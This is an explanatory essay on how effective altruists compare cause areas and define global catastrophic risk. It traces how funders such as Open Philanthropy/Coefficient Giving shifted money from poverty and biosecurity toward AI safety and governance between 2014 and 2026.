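# Global catastrophic risk as a cause area, and why it leads people from other causes to AI governance

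## Cause areas, global catastrophic risk and how effective altruists compare problems

Effective altruism is a movement and research programme whose members try to work out how a given amount of money or time can help others most, and act on the answer. It grew up in the late 2000s around GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, and Giving What We Can, an Oxford group whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Both concentrated on global poverty, and farmed animals soon became a second concern. Since then, many members and funders have added the risk of worldwide catastrophe to their priorities, above all from artificial intelligence. Some people have left careers in development or animal advocacy for AI governance, which covers the laws, policies, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI. They usually have an argument for the move, which is hard to follow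 without knowing how effective altruists classify and compare problems.

### Cause areas and cause neutrality

A cause area is a broad problem, such as global poverty, that a donor or someone choosing a career treats as one unit when deciding where resources should go. It contains interventions, such as handing out bed nets against malaria, and the organisations that carry them out. The boundaries between causes are a matter of convention. Animal welfare can count as one cause or as two (farmed animals and wild ones), and causes could be split further until each was a single programme in a single country. A reader made this point in the discussion of *Doing Prioritization Better*, a survey of how the movement spends its research effort, and the reply was that the distinction between cause and intervention does collapse at the limit. Broad causes still call for a different kind of judgement,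 because a meaningful cost-effectiveness analysis is possible for a particular campaign but not for "animals".

Cause neutrality means choosing among cause areas on their merits, regardless of what one cared about beforehand. Donors more often hear the opposite advice, to pick the cause closest to their heart and then find a good charity for it. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Cause Prioritisation* gives the usual objection. A person who chooses this way may land on a problem that is small or hard to make progress on, and is more likely to land on one that already gets plenty of attention, since those are the problems people hear about. Neutrality applies to how someone chooses a cause, and a person who chooses impartially may well go on to spend decades committed to one, such as chicken welfare.

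According to another commenter on *Doing Prioritization Better*, GiveWell began with a search of this kind. Its staff looked at standard charitable fields such as education, found them unpromising on the available evidence, and settled on global poverty. The commenter thought they may have settled too quickly, given the causes the movement later added. A cause-neutral person holds their current cause provisionally, so switching to another looks more like a correction than desertion.

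### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

To compare problems as unlike as malaria and nuclear war, effective altruists use three factors: how big the problem is, how few resources already go to it, and how far more effort would reduce it. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the movement's main discussion site, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, first developed the scheme around 2013. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, adopted that version. It defines the factors so that they multiply:

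good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of the first bracket and the numerator of the second, so it cancels, as does "% increase in resources" between the second and third. This leaves good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

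Suppose there are two diseases. Disease A causes the loss of a million years of healthy life each year and receives $50 million. Disease B causes a tenth as much loss, is somewhat harder to make progress on, and receives $1 million.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained per 1% of the problem solved | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| % of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 | 0.05 |
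| Cost of 1% more resources | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Healthy years gained per extra dollar | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Cost of one healthy year | $500 | $200 |

Disease B is a tenth as large a problem as Disease A and half as tractable, but an extra dollar raises the effort against it by fifty times as large a percentage. Overall, the dollar does two and a half times as much good against Disease B.

Neglectedness carries this much weight because returns are assumed to diminish. People take the best opportunities first, and according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, returns most likely fall off logarithmically, so each doubling of resources produces about the same further progress. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to 1/R, where R is the resources already committed, and a problem with a fiftieth of the funding offers fifty times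 as much progress per dollar, other things equal. Other things are often not equal, and a low budget counts in a problem's favour only where other people have neglected it for bad reasons. For example, ageing lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study its causes, but one reason for the neglect is that many scientists think the problem is very hard.

Because the factors can differ by many powers of ten, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a tenfold difference, and adds the scores instead of multiplying. About $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to the fight against factory farming, so factory farming is more than a thousand times as neglected. Importance also varies enormously. Tractability seems to vary less. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*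 argues that one cause can easily be 300 times the size of another, but that a claim that it is 100 times as tractable needs special support. For example, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the effort might cut the damage from an easy problem by 10 to 100 per cent and solve another 1 per cent of a slow one.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that its scores are rough. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems are four points apart, a hundredfold difference, and considers a gap of three points or fewer a close call. Diseases A and B are less than one point apart in the calculation above, too close to rank with confidence by this standard. The scores also sometimes imply that work on one problem is 10,000 times as effective as work on another, which 80,000 Hours does not believe. A very high score may only reflect a mistake, and work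 on an unfashionable problem can turn out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw.

For people choosing a career, personal fit is a fourth factor. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median person, and its scale allows up to four points for fit. It requires the same four-point gap between two problems before it trusts their ranking. A gifted epidemiologist could therefore accept every premise about the importance of AI and still do more good in malaria control, though 80,000 Hours also warns that people underestimate how much skill and enthusiasm they can develop for a new subject.

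Critics inside the movement object to the framework on several grounds, mainly that it ranks problems, while donors fund particular projects. A pressing problem may have no good projects to fund this year, and a crowded one may include an excellent charity that is short of money. If donors know what a bed net costs and how many deaths it prevents, they can estimate cost-effectiveness directly, without the three factors. But they can't fill in the middle bracket without knowing what extra money would achieve, so the formula seems to require as an input what it was supposed to calculate.

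A problem's score also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is a promising part of the larger problem. In the extreme case, a single poor person whom no charity has reached is a completely neglected problem with an infinite score, though helping her does no more good than helping her neighbour. Some problems also don't have diminishing returns, because early work yields little until the rest is finished. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with a factor they call leverage. According to the EA Forum entry, this extends the scheme to problems with constant or increasing returns.

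80,000 Hours accepts much of this, and agrees that it makes sense to compare past interventions directly when studies of them measure the same outcome. But nobody has such data for most political advocacy, where circumstances keep changing, or for original research, where no one knows how long a discovery will take. In those fields, the framework splits one unanswerable question into three that people can at least debate separately, and the comparison is fair if the problems are similarly broad.

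This seems right as a defence of using the framework to decide where to look first, but it does not justify funding a project merely because its cause scored well. AI governance consists largely of advocacy and research, so project data are scarcest in the cause where persuading people depends most on the scores.

### Expected value and the case for not using one scale

The three factors are based on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme is certain to save 1,000 lives and another has one chance in a thousand of saving 2 million. The second has the higher expected value, at 2,000 lives, although in 999 cases out of 1,000 it saves nobody. 80,000 Hours applies the same rule when it gives a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a sure solution to a tenth of it, though it notes that people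 who dislike risk may reasonably value the two differently.

Most work against catastrophes looks like the second programme, so its estimated value depends heavily on how the probability is estimated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković discuss this problem in the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that helped to define the field. Craters and telescope surveys allow fairly good estimates of the risk from asteroids, but there is no rigorous way to assign a probability to a serious terrorist attack with a biological weapon in the next ten years. They conclude that one must estimate anyway, since considering only the measurable risks would mean ignoring many of the largest. That is a fair point, but it means using numbers of very different reliability in the same calculation. If the one chance in a thousand above was a guess and the true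 chance is one in a million, the second programme saves two lives in expectation and does much worse than the first.

Comparing a health programme with a programme against human extinction also requires an exchange rate between them. The 80,000 Hours rubric places a 1 per cent reduction in the risk of extinction on the same row as saving a billion years of healthy life every year, and gives the end of extreme poverty as an example of something that size. The organisation calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says they depend on big value judgements, including how much future people and animals count. It also warns that its yardsticks lag behind its latest thinking. Changing the exchange rate by a factor of 100 moves the two causes four points relative to each other, which is enough to turn a close call into a confident ranking.

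A funder might for this reason refuse to compare every cause on one scale. In 2016 Karnofsky, by then running the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, called this approach "worldview diversification". A worldview here is a set of moral and empirical assumptions that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview combines trust in trial evidence with concern for people alive now, and it favours global health. Another places heavy weight on the suffering of animals. A third places great weight on future generations and so favours work on catastrophic risk. The funder gives substantial money to the causes favoured by each worldview it finds highly plausible, even if its best guess favours one worldview over the others.

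There are two main reasons to divide a budget among causes rather than rank them all on a single scale. First, if a funder scores every cause on one scale, the entire budget goes to the cause with the highest score, and that score tends to come from the assumption with the biggest numbers attached, which may not be the one the funder believes most firmly. Second, returns diminish, so a large funder that puts everything into one field uses up the good opportunities there while leaving excellent ones elsewhere unfunded. In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments*, Davis (2025) supports the first reason by arguing that most of the interesting conclusions about which cause beats which rest on philosophical evidence too fragile to justify much certainty. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026), the research organisation that published his article,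 launched a fund that pools donations and divides them among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

Splitting the money also has drawbacks. If one of the worldviews is correct, the funder has wasted much of the budget by that worldview's standards. It is also hard to see how to set the shares without some of the cross-cause comparison that the policy was meant to avoid. Still, if funders compare all causes on one scale, a strong enough case for catastrophic risk would justify giving it the whole budget. Using several scales lets them give it a share, so they can fund AI work without first rejecting the case for poverty or animals.

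### Three definitions of global catastrophic risk

Bostrom and Ćirković use "global catastrophic risk" loosely to mean a risk that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region escaped unharmed. They deliberately leave the term vague between these rough bounds.

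By this standard global catastrophes have happened many times. Their list of examples, which they call very partial, includes the Black Death, the two world wars, the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. The last two took place in one country, so the death toll matters more than geographic reach. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, restates the threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion and adds that these are risks of the highest magnitude whatever their probability. A very unlikely disaster therefore still counts, which matters for risks that nobody can show to be likely. The editors also include hazards that may not exist, such as an accident at a particle collider, because a danger we can't rule out is a risk given what we know, and it can be rational to avoid it.

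Open Philanthropy, which began inside GiveWell and now calls itself Coefficient Giving, used a different definition in 2014, when it was choosing which of these risks to fund. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) defines them as risks that could change "the very long-term trajectory of humanity" for the worse. The outcomes range from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards, through the end of industrial civilisation, to human extinction. The definition sets no minimum death toll, so a disaster that killed tens of millions could fall outside it if the world returned to its earlier course.

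The US Congress supplied a third definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which orders the Secretary of Homeland Security and the emergency-management administrator to coordinate an assessment of such risks and to report every ten years. The Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of something grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. The definition doesn't give a number or require the harm to last. The bill as first introduced read "harm, set back, or destroy", but dropping "destroy" changes little, since whatever destroys civilisation also harms it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use the statutory wording almost word for word in a report on the Act's subject for the research institute RAND.

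### Existential risk, extinction risk and longtermism

Extinction risk is the risk that no human beings remain. Existential risk usually covers more. Bostrom and Ćirković define an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically, compared with what would otherwise have been possible. The second case includes a world where people survive but remain forever in a condition far below what they could have reached. Every extinction risk is therefore existential, and every existential risk is a global catastrophic risk. Some global catastrophes are not existential, such as the Black Death, from which Europe recovered.

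People use these terms inconsistently, though. Seth Baum, a risk researcher, told GiveWell (2014) that two definitions of existential risk were common, one limited to extinction and one broader, and that many people used "global catastrophic risk" to mean roughly the broader one. The U.S. Code uses the narrow definition, which covers only extinction.

Even philosophers who accept the wide sense disagree about what an existential catastrophe takes away. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys the options, including a loss of potential and a loss of expected value. These would differ if, for example, a collapse left a few thousand survivors with a slim chance of rebuilding everything. Their potential would be intact, in the sense that a great future would remain possible, but its expected value would have fallen by almost all of its former amount because that future would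 be so improbable. Someone who defines the term by expected value would call this an existential catastrophe on the day of the collapse, while someone who defines it by potential might have to wait to find out whether the survivors rebuild.

Longtermism, by contrast, is the moral view that improving the long-term future is a key priority. Someone can want to stop pandemics purely for the sake of people alive now, and a longtermist may prefer spending on better institutions to spending on averting disasters. Longtermism still bears on catastrophic risk because, as Bostrom and Ćirković observe, how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a lesser one depends very sensitively on how much weight one gives to people who may never exist.

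### Five cases

An asteroid the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs would count as a global catastrophic risk under all three definitions, but the definitions differ on more ordinary dangers. The judgments below apply each definition's wording to specific cases, including some that its drafters did not discuss.

| Case | Bostrom and Ćirković | Berger | The 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
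| 1918 influenza | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Antibiotic resistance | Only if deaths add up over years | No | Doubtful |
| Severe climate change | Yes, over the long run | Only the worst outcomes | Yes, if sudden and severe |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes, if large enough | Yes |
| Lasting AI-enabled dictatorship | Yes, if worldwide | Yes | Unclear |

Bostrom and Ćirković list the 1918 influenza, which killed more than 10 million people, among past catastrophes. The Act puts "severe global pandemics" first among its examples of threats, and an event need only do significant harm to count. The 1918 influenza probably fails the trajectory test, because life expectancy and incomes kept rising through the twentieth century and it is hard to point to a way in which humanity is still worse off because of the outbreak. A deadlier pandemic might pass, so funders can use Berger's definition and still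 care a lot about influenza.

Antibiotic resistance is the clearest example of a problem that the trajectory test excludes. Berger notes that humanity lived without antibiotics until about 1940, and that most of the gains against infectious disease came before then, so losing these drugs would be a grave public-health problem but would not threaten civilisation. Counting deaths gives a less clear answer, because resistance kills people continuously, and whether it becomes a catastrophe of 10 million deaths depends on how many years one adds together. Bostrom and Ćirković admit that their own list would change with how one separates and classifies chronic conditions. The Act's phrase "events or incidents" also fits a slow process badly.

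Climate change is also slow, but it can build towards something larger. In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković saw no significant global catastrophic risk from it for several decades, but worried about what emissions might do over many decades or centuries. Berger lists only its "worse-than-expected consequences". The Act's examples include "sudden and severe changes to the climate". Steady warming that did great damage over a century would fit that example poorly, though it could still meet the Act's general definition.

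All three definitions cover a large nuclear war, which the Act mentions by name, but they differ on a small one. An exchange between two countries that killed 10 million people would meet the threshold in Bostrom and Ćirković even if it had no further effects. It would meet the trajectory test only if it led to something more, such as a wider war or a collapse of harvests caused by soot.

The last case is a government that uses AI to watch its citizens and replace disloyal officials and soldiers, and so stays in power indefinitely. Such a regime might kill relatively few people, but Bostrom and Ćirković still count it, because they define the damage in terms of well-being, treat the death toll only as a rough guide, and include "worldwide tyrannies" among their candidates. If it were permanent and bad enough, it would also be an existential catastrophe in their sense. The trajectory test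 fits this case even better, since the problem is the regime's permanence. In a separate list of risks, Open Philanthropy included an oppressive government gaining power over a substantial part of the world, and noted that technology could improve such a government's tools for monitoring and controlling people. However, that list measured catastrophe by lost progress in living standards, so it would exclude a dictatorship that kept its subjects prosperous.

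It is uncertain whether a global dictatorship would count as a global catastrophic risk under the Act. The Act's examples include intentional threats from emerging technologies, and a lawyer could argue that a global loss of political freedom sets civilisation back. But the statute mostly covers failures of critical infrastructure and events that happen at an identifiable time, and a competent dictator would keep infrastructure working. The regime could not count as an existential risk in American law either, because humanity would survive. 80,000 Hours now lists "extreme power concentration" among its core problems, next to AI systems that seek power for themselves. Someone who goes into AI governance to prevent such a concentration of power is working on a global catastrophic risk by the two older definitions, but perhaps not by the one Congress enacted.

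## How global catastrophic risk became a cause area

Philosophers were arguing that human extinction deserved special attention about thirty years before any large effective-altruist funder spent money on preventing it. The funders took up the subject in separate decisions between 2011 and 2016, and the people involved recorded their reasons and disagreements at the time. For most of that period, they did not expect AI to get the largest share of the money.

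### The ideas, 1984 to 2008

In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit set out a comparison that many later writers start from. He imagines three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the survivors of the first war could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

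Nick Bostrom turned this comparison into a research subject. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, he named this class of disasters and argued that they need a method of their own, because societies usually learn to handle dangers by trial and error, which is impossible when an error kills everyone. His examples included nuclear war, engineered pathogens and a badly programmed superintelligence, so AI was one of the many risks on the list from the start. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that safety matters far more than the speed of technological progress because so many people might one day live.

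In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which paid researchers to work on these questions. In 2008 he and Ćirković published an edited volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Its contributors included specialists on asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear weapons, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who wrote the chapter on artificial intelligence. The book also covered disasters well short of extinction, which readers could worry about without sharing Parfit's judgment. Although the subject now had a literature, hardly any donors funded work on it.

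### How the idea reached the poverty groups

Much of what happened next depended on who worked near whom. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had published with Bostrom in 2006, founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009 with William MacAskill. Its pledge originally covered only charities that fight poverty in developing countries, but in 2014 the group broadened it to include any effective way of improving other people's lives. People from the same circle started 80,000 Hours in 2011. The umbrella organisation for both groups later shared an office building with the Future of Humanity Institute, so someone who came to Oxford to promote malaria charities could easily meet people who studied extinction.

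The money came separately, through GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The two organizations began working closely together in 2011. GiveWell recommended only a handful of proven health charities, and giving away a fortune that large required a wider search. It therefore set up GiveWell Labs, which could consider projects in any field, even without trial evidence. This became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. The later decisions all depended on the creation of GiveWell Labs, because GiveWell's original standard of evidence would have excluded any work against a disaster that has never happened.

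Some of the same people worked on both sides. Karnofsky (2014) reported in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* that Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee then at the Future of Humanity Institute, had begun investigating further risks for the project on contract and would start full-time in December. Alexander Berger, then a GiveWell researcher and now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, looked for people who compared catastrophic risks with one another and found that most had ties to effective altruism. This may have been because the movement had reached a neglected subject early, but it also meant that the staff were testing the idea largely on people who already believed it.

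### Berger's memo of 2014

Open Philanthropy aimed to make substantial commitments to a few causes by the end of 2014. Such a commitment meant several years of staff time and a readiness to spend $5 million to $30 million a year on the cause. In June, Berger published his view of which catastrophic risks should qualify. He applied the three factors from the previous section, with "crowdedness" in place of neglectedness.

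The risks did well on importance, but the case for the cause depended on new technologies, which could be much more dangerous than natural disasters, and on how much weight one gives to future generations. Global catastrophes from natural causes are so rare that Berger estimated their expected toll at perhaps hundreds or thousands of deaths a year, far below malaria's.

Global catastrophic risks also appealed as a cause because most of them received little attention or funding. Insurers and governments tend to neglect events they consider very unlikely, and the people who would benefit from prevention are either unborn or so dispersed across the world that no group lobbies for them. US foundations spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. Berger knew of no other catastrophic risk on which philanthropists spent as much as $10 million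 a year.

The case was weakest on tractability, because nobody has much experience of such threats, people may have to get the response right the first time, and a donor would struggle to tell whether a grant had reduced the risk. Berger tentatively concluded that the other two factors outweighed this weakness. He did not multiply the three factors together, but a tractability close enough to zero would cancel any advantage in the other two, so his conclusion rests on a judgment that tractability was not that low.

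He then compared the individual risks. The main candidates came out as follows.

| Risk | Reason to fund it | Reason for doubt | Berger's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Natural pandemics now, engineered ones later | Unclear what a donor should fund | First |
| Geoengineering | Possible emergency response to severe warming | Might weaken efforts to cut emissions | Second |
| Artificial intelligence | Machines might outperform people at most intellectual work | Most academic AI researchers were unworried | Third, with low confidence |
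| Nuclear weapons | Potential for extreme harm | Other foundations already active | Passed over |
| Large volcanic eruptions | Could cause major crop failures | Hard to predict, impossible to prevent | Passed over |
| Asteroids | Could cause a global catastrophe | NASA already tracked 93% of those large enough | Passed over |

Berger thought each of his top three risks had perhaps a 1 per cent or greater chance, over the next 50 to 100 years, of doing enough harm to change the course of civilisation, though he called this very difficult to quantify. He ranked biosecurity first because it combined a credible present danger with a more speculative future one. The US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation active in the field, and a small donor might influence how the government spent its much larger budget. Geoengineering here means deliberately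 cooling the planet, for example by reflecting sunlight. Berger wanted research and rules for it rather than its use, partly because even a small country might be able to afford to try it alone. His rough survey found only about $10 million a year of support worldwide.

He was inclined to defer to AI experts, most of whom did not see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. He stayed interested because he had not seen credible AI researchers defend this lack of concern in a rigorous public assessment. He thought a donor might usefully fund one, even if it concluded that the majority was right. He guessed that if Open Philanthropy did take up AI, it would spend less on it than on the other two.

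Karnofsky disagreed in a note inside the memo. He saw AI as more promising "to a fairly substantial degree", and thought the stakes could justify work even if the chance of having an effect was fairly low. He also asked why so few people were preparing. Others might have looked into it and found good reason to wait, or they might have neglected something useful. He guessed they had neglected it, and hoped to make AI a priority if that proved right.

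Karnofsky seems to ask the right question. Expert consensus is strong evidence when the experts have studied the problem, but much weaker when they haven't yet done so. His appeal to the stakes is less persuasive on its own, because the same reasoning would support work on any terrible enough danger, however unlikely. To rank AI above other dangers, he also needed some reason to think an AI catastrophe was likely and preventable.

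### AI becomes a priority, 2015 to 2016

In October 2014 Karnofsky still listed biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders, with AI under a shallower investigation. The staff then put that investigation on hold because the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with risks from technology, was planning a conference on AI for January 2015. Two staff members attended.

In a post a few weeks later, Open Philanthropy described the conference as a "major update". An open letter from the conference had persuaded its staff that a wide range of people with relevant expertise thought AI posed real risks and that useful research could be done in advance. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for such research. Open Philanthropy now called the cause highly important, although Musk's donation made it harder to tell how neglected it still was.

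The letter only partly resolved Berger's main doubt. He had asked for a rigorous assessment of whether fast progress towards powerful autonomous agents was dangerous, but a researcher could sign a general call for safety research while thinking such agents were a century away. The letter did show that concern about AI was now respectable among computer scientists, which mattered to a funder that hoped to pay them to do safety research.

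Biosecurity stayed at the top of Open Philanthropy's list in 2015, partly because it suited a full-time specialist. AI was in the next group, with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and projects that cut across several risks. That August, Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute's research programme to fund more of the strong proposals.

Open Philanthropy made the larger commitment in May 2016, when Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the coming year. His argument concerned "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it within 20 years at 10 per cent or more and argued that very few people were preparing for it. He also thought that his staff and their technical advisers knew the subject unusually well. Within months Open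 Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, one of the few prominent computer scientists Berger had said were worried about AI. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined the board.

Between the memo and these grants, computer scientists' opinions had shifted, and Karnofsky had given a numerical estimate of how soon the technology might arrive. But nobody had shown that a grant could reduce the risk. Berger concedes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early funding felt highly speculative and that the field lacked talented people and a clear strategy.

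So the early money went largely into training people and starting research centres. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project, a summer programme that prepared software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort of what became MATS had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security, some of them in government institutes. Those figures show that money can create a profession, but they don't measure how much safer the profession has made anyone, so Berger's doubt about measuring progress still applies.

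### A public case, and the money from FTX

Until 2020 most of this argument took place on blogs and in academic papers. That March, as the first pandemic lockdowns began, Ord published *The Precipice*, which presented the argument to general readers with his own estimates of the odds of each kind of catastrophe. He dates the period of danger from the first atomic test in 1945, when humanity began to gain the power to destroy itself. To show how neglected these risks are, he points out that the body overseeing the international ban on biological weapons had a smaller annual budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Ord had also founded Giving What We Can, which probably helped the book with readers who had come to effective altruism through concern about poverty.

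The cause then briefly gained a second very rich backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In February 2022, FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund, with Beckstead in charge. The fund aimed to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI and pandemics. By the summer it had committed about $130 million.

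FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never received money they had planned around, while others had to consider repaying money they had spent. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several of the movement's best-known groups, eventually agreed to repay almost $27 million. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of the movement. Its resources had also shrunk, because Good Ventures' wealth depended largely on the share price of Facebook's parent company, which fell by well over half that year.

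A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, the head of Wild Animal Initiative, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that effective altruists learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Catastrophic-risk groups were especially exposed because they had few other donors, whereas GiveWell's charities had thousands.

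In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Berger links the change to its growing work with donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors contributed over $200 million in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, but Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, still supplied most of the total of more than $1 billion.

### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than half in 2025. Its technical AI safety team, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended, made $46 million in grants in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives figures for a broader portfolio that also includes security and training.

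| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | About $100 million | About $100 million | $1 billion |

The first two entries in the GiveWell row are an average, based on the $300 million over three years that the organisation committed in October 2023.

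In 2014 Berger ranked biosecurity first and expected AI to get the least money of the three, but AI now receives more than five times as much as biosecurity. Although he warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not grow dramatically that year because his staff were short of time, they committed $352 million in August alone. They say they increased their giving because powerful AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to grow before new donors appear. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

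Neither the letter nor the September announcement gives a separate total for AI governance, and the categories make it hard to infer one. Training programmes supply staff to governments as well as laboratories, and Epoch AI's published data on AI progress is useful to both officials and researchers. Coefficient Giving also has a policy team in Washington, whose grants may fall outside the billion dollars. That figure therefore can't be reliably cited as funding for governance.

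Smaller funders lean even more towards AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $34 million in 2025. Roughly 86 per cent went to AI, and about half of the rest to biosecurity. Nuclear war and general disaster preparedness used to get a larger share.

Funding for global health is still growing alongside the new cause. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for the following year, which was already an increase. Seven months later it raised that to $1 billion, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). That is about as much as it expects to spend on the whole AI portfolio above, and it excludes the rest of its health and development work. Later in 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant to date, $212 million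 for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with another $64 million coming from GiveWell. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and its total for 2026 may approach or exceed $1 billion.

The increase has a lot to do with AI. Coefficient Giving expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years, much of it dependent on what it calls "extremely volatile assets", and prefers to fund good health projects now rather than wait until donors are competing for them. It also thinks AI could, if all goes well, make the world so much richer that health charity has less to do later. To spend faster, it has halved its cost-effectiveness standard. A health project now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for up to $100, which implies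 that the old limit was about $50.

The two increases differ in how long they may last. Coefficient Giving calls the GiveWell money a one-off surge, but aims to keep expanding its AI work for as long as it finds projects worth backing. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it describes the surge as a bet that other donors will take over, and acknowledges that their money may never come.

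### The Anthropic donors

Many of the expected donors work at Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models. Several of its founders have links to effective altruism, and all seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which raised the pledge's value to $112 billion. For comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

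In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts. According to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, TechCrunch valued the fund at about $80 billion, the staff pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion.

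Charities can't spend any of this yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. The share price also fell below the offer price within a week of the listing.

It is also unclear how much will go to catastrophic risk. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that AI safety and groups close to effective altruism will receive a good deal of the staff money, but anti-poverty and animal charities are preparing for it too. Anthropic's fund covers a wider range of causes. It may make large gifts to ordinary non-profits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so campaigners for AI legislation will need other sources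 of money.

If the money arrives, the field will depend on the value of the companies its members worry about, as it already does to some extent. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and he and Tuna have since moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally. The blogger Kevin Bass alleges that money from this stake reaches METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and compromises its judgment of Anthropic. In *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Protos repeats the allegation without checking it, and notes that METR says it refuses money from AI laboratories, though it accepts free use of their models for testing.

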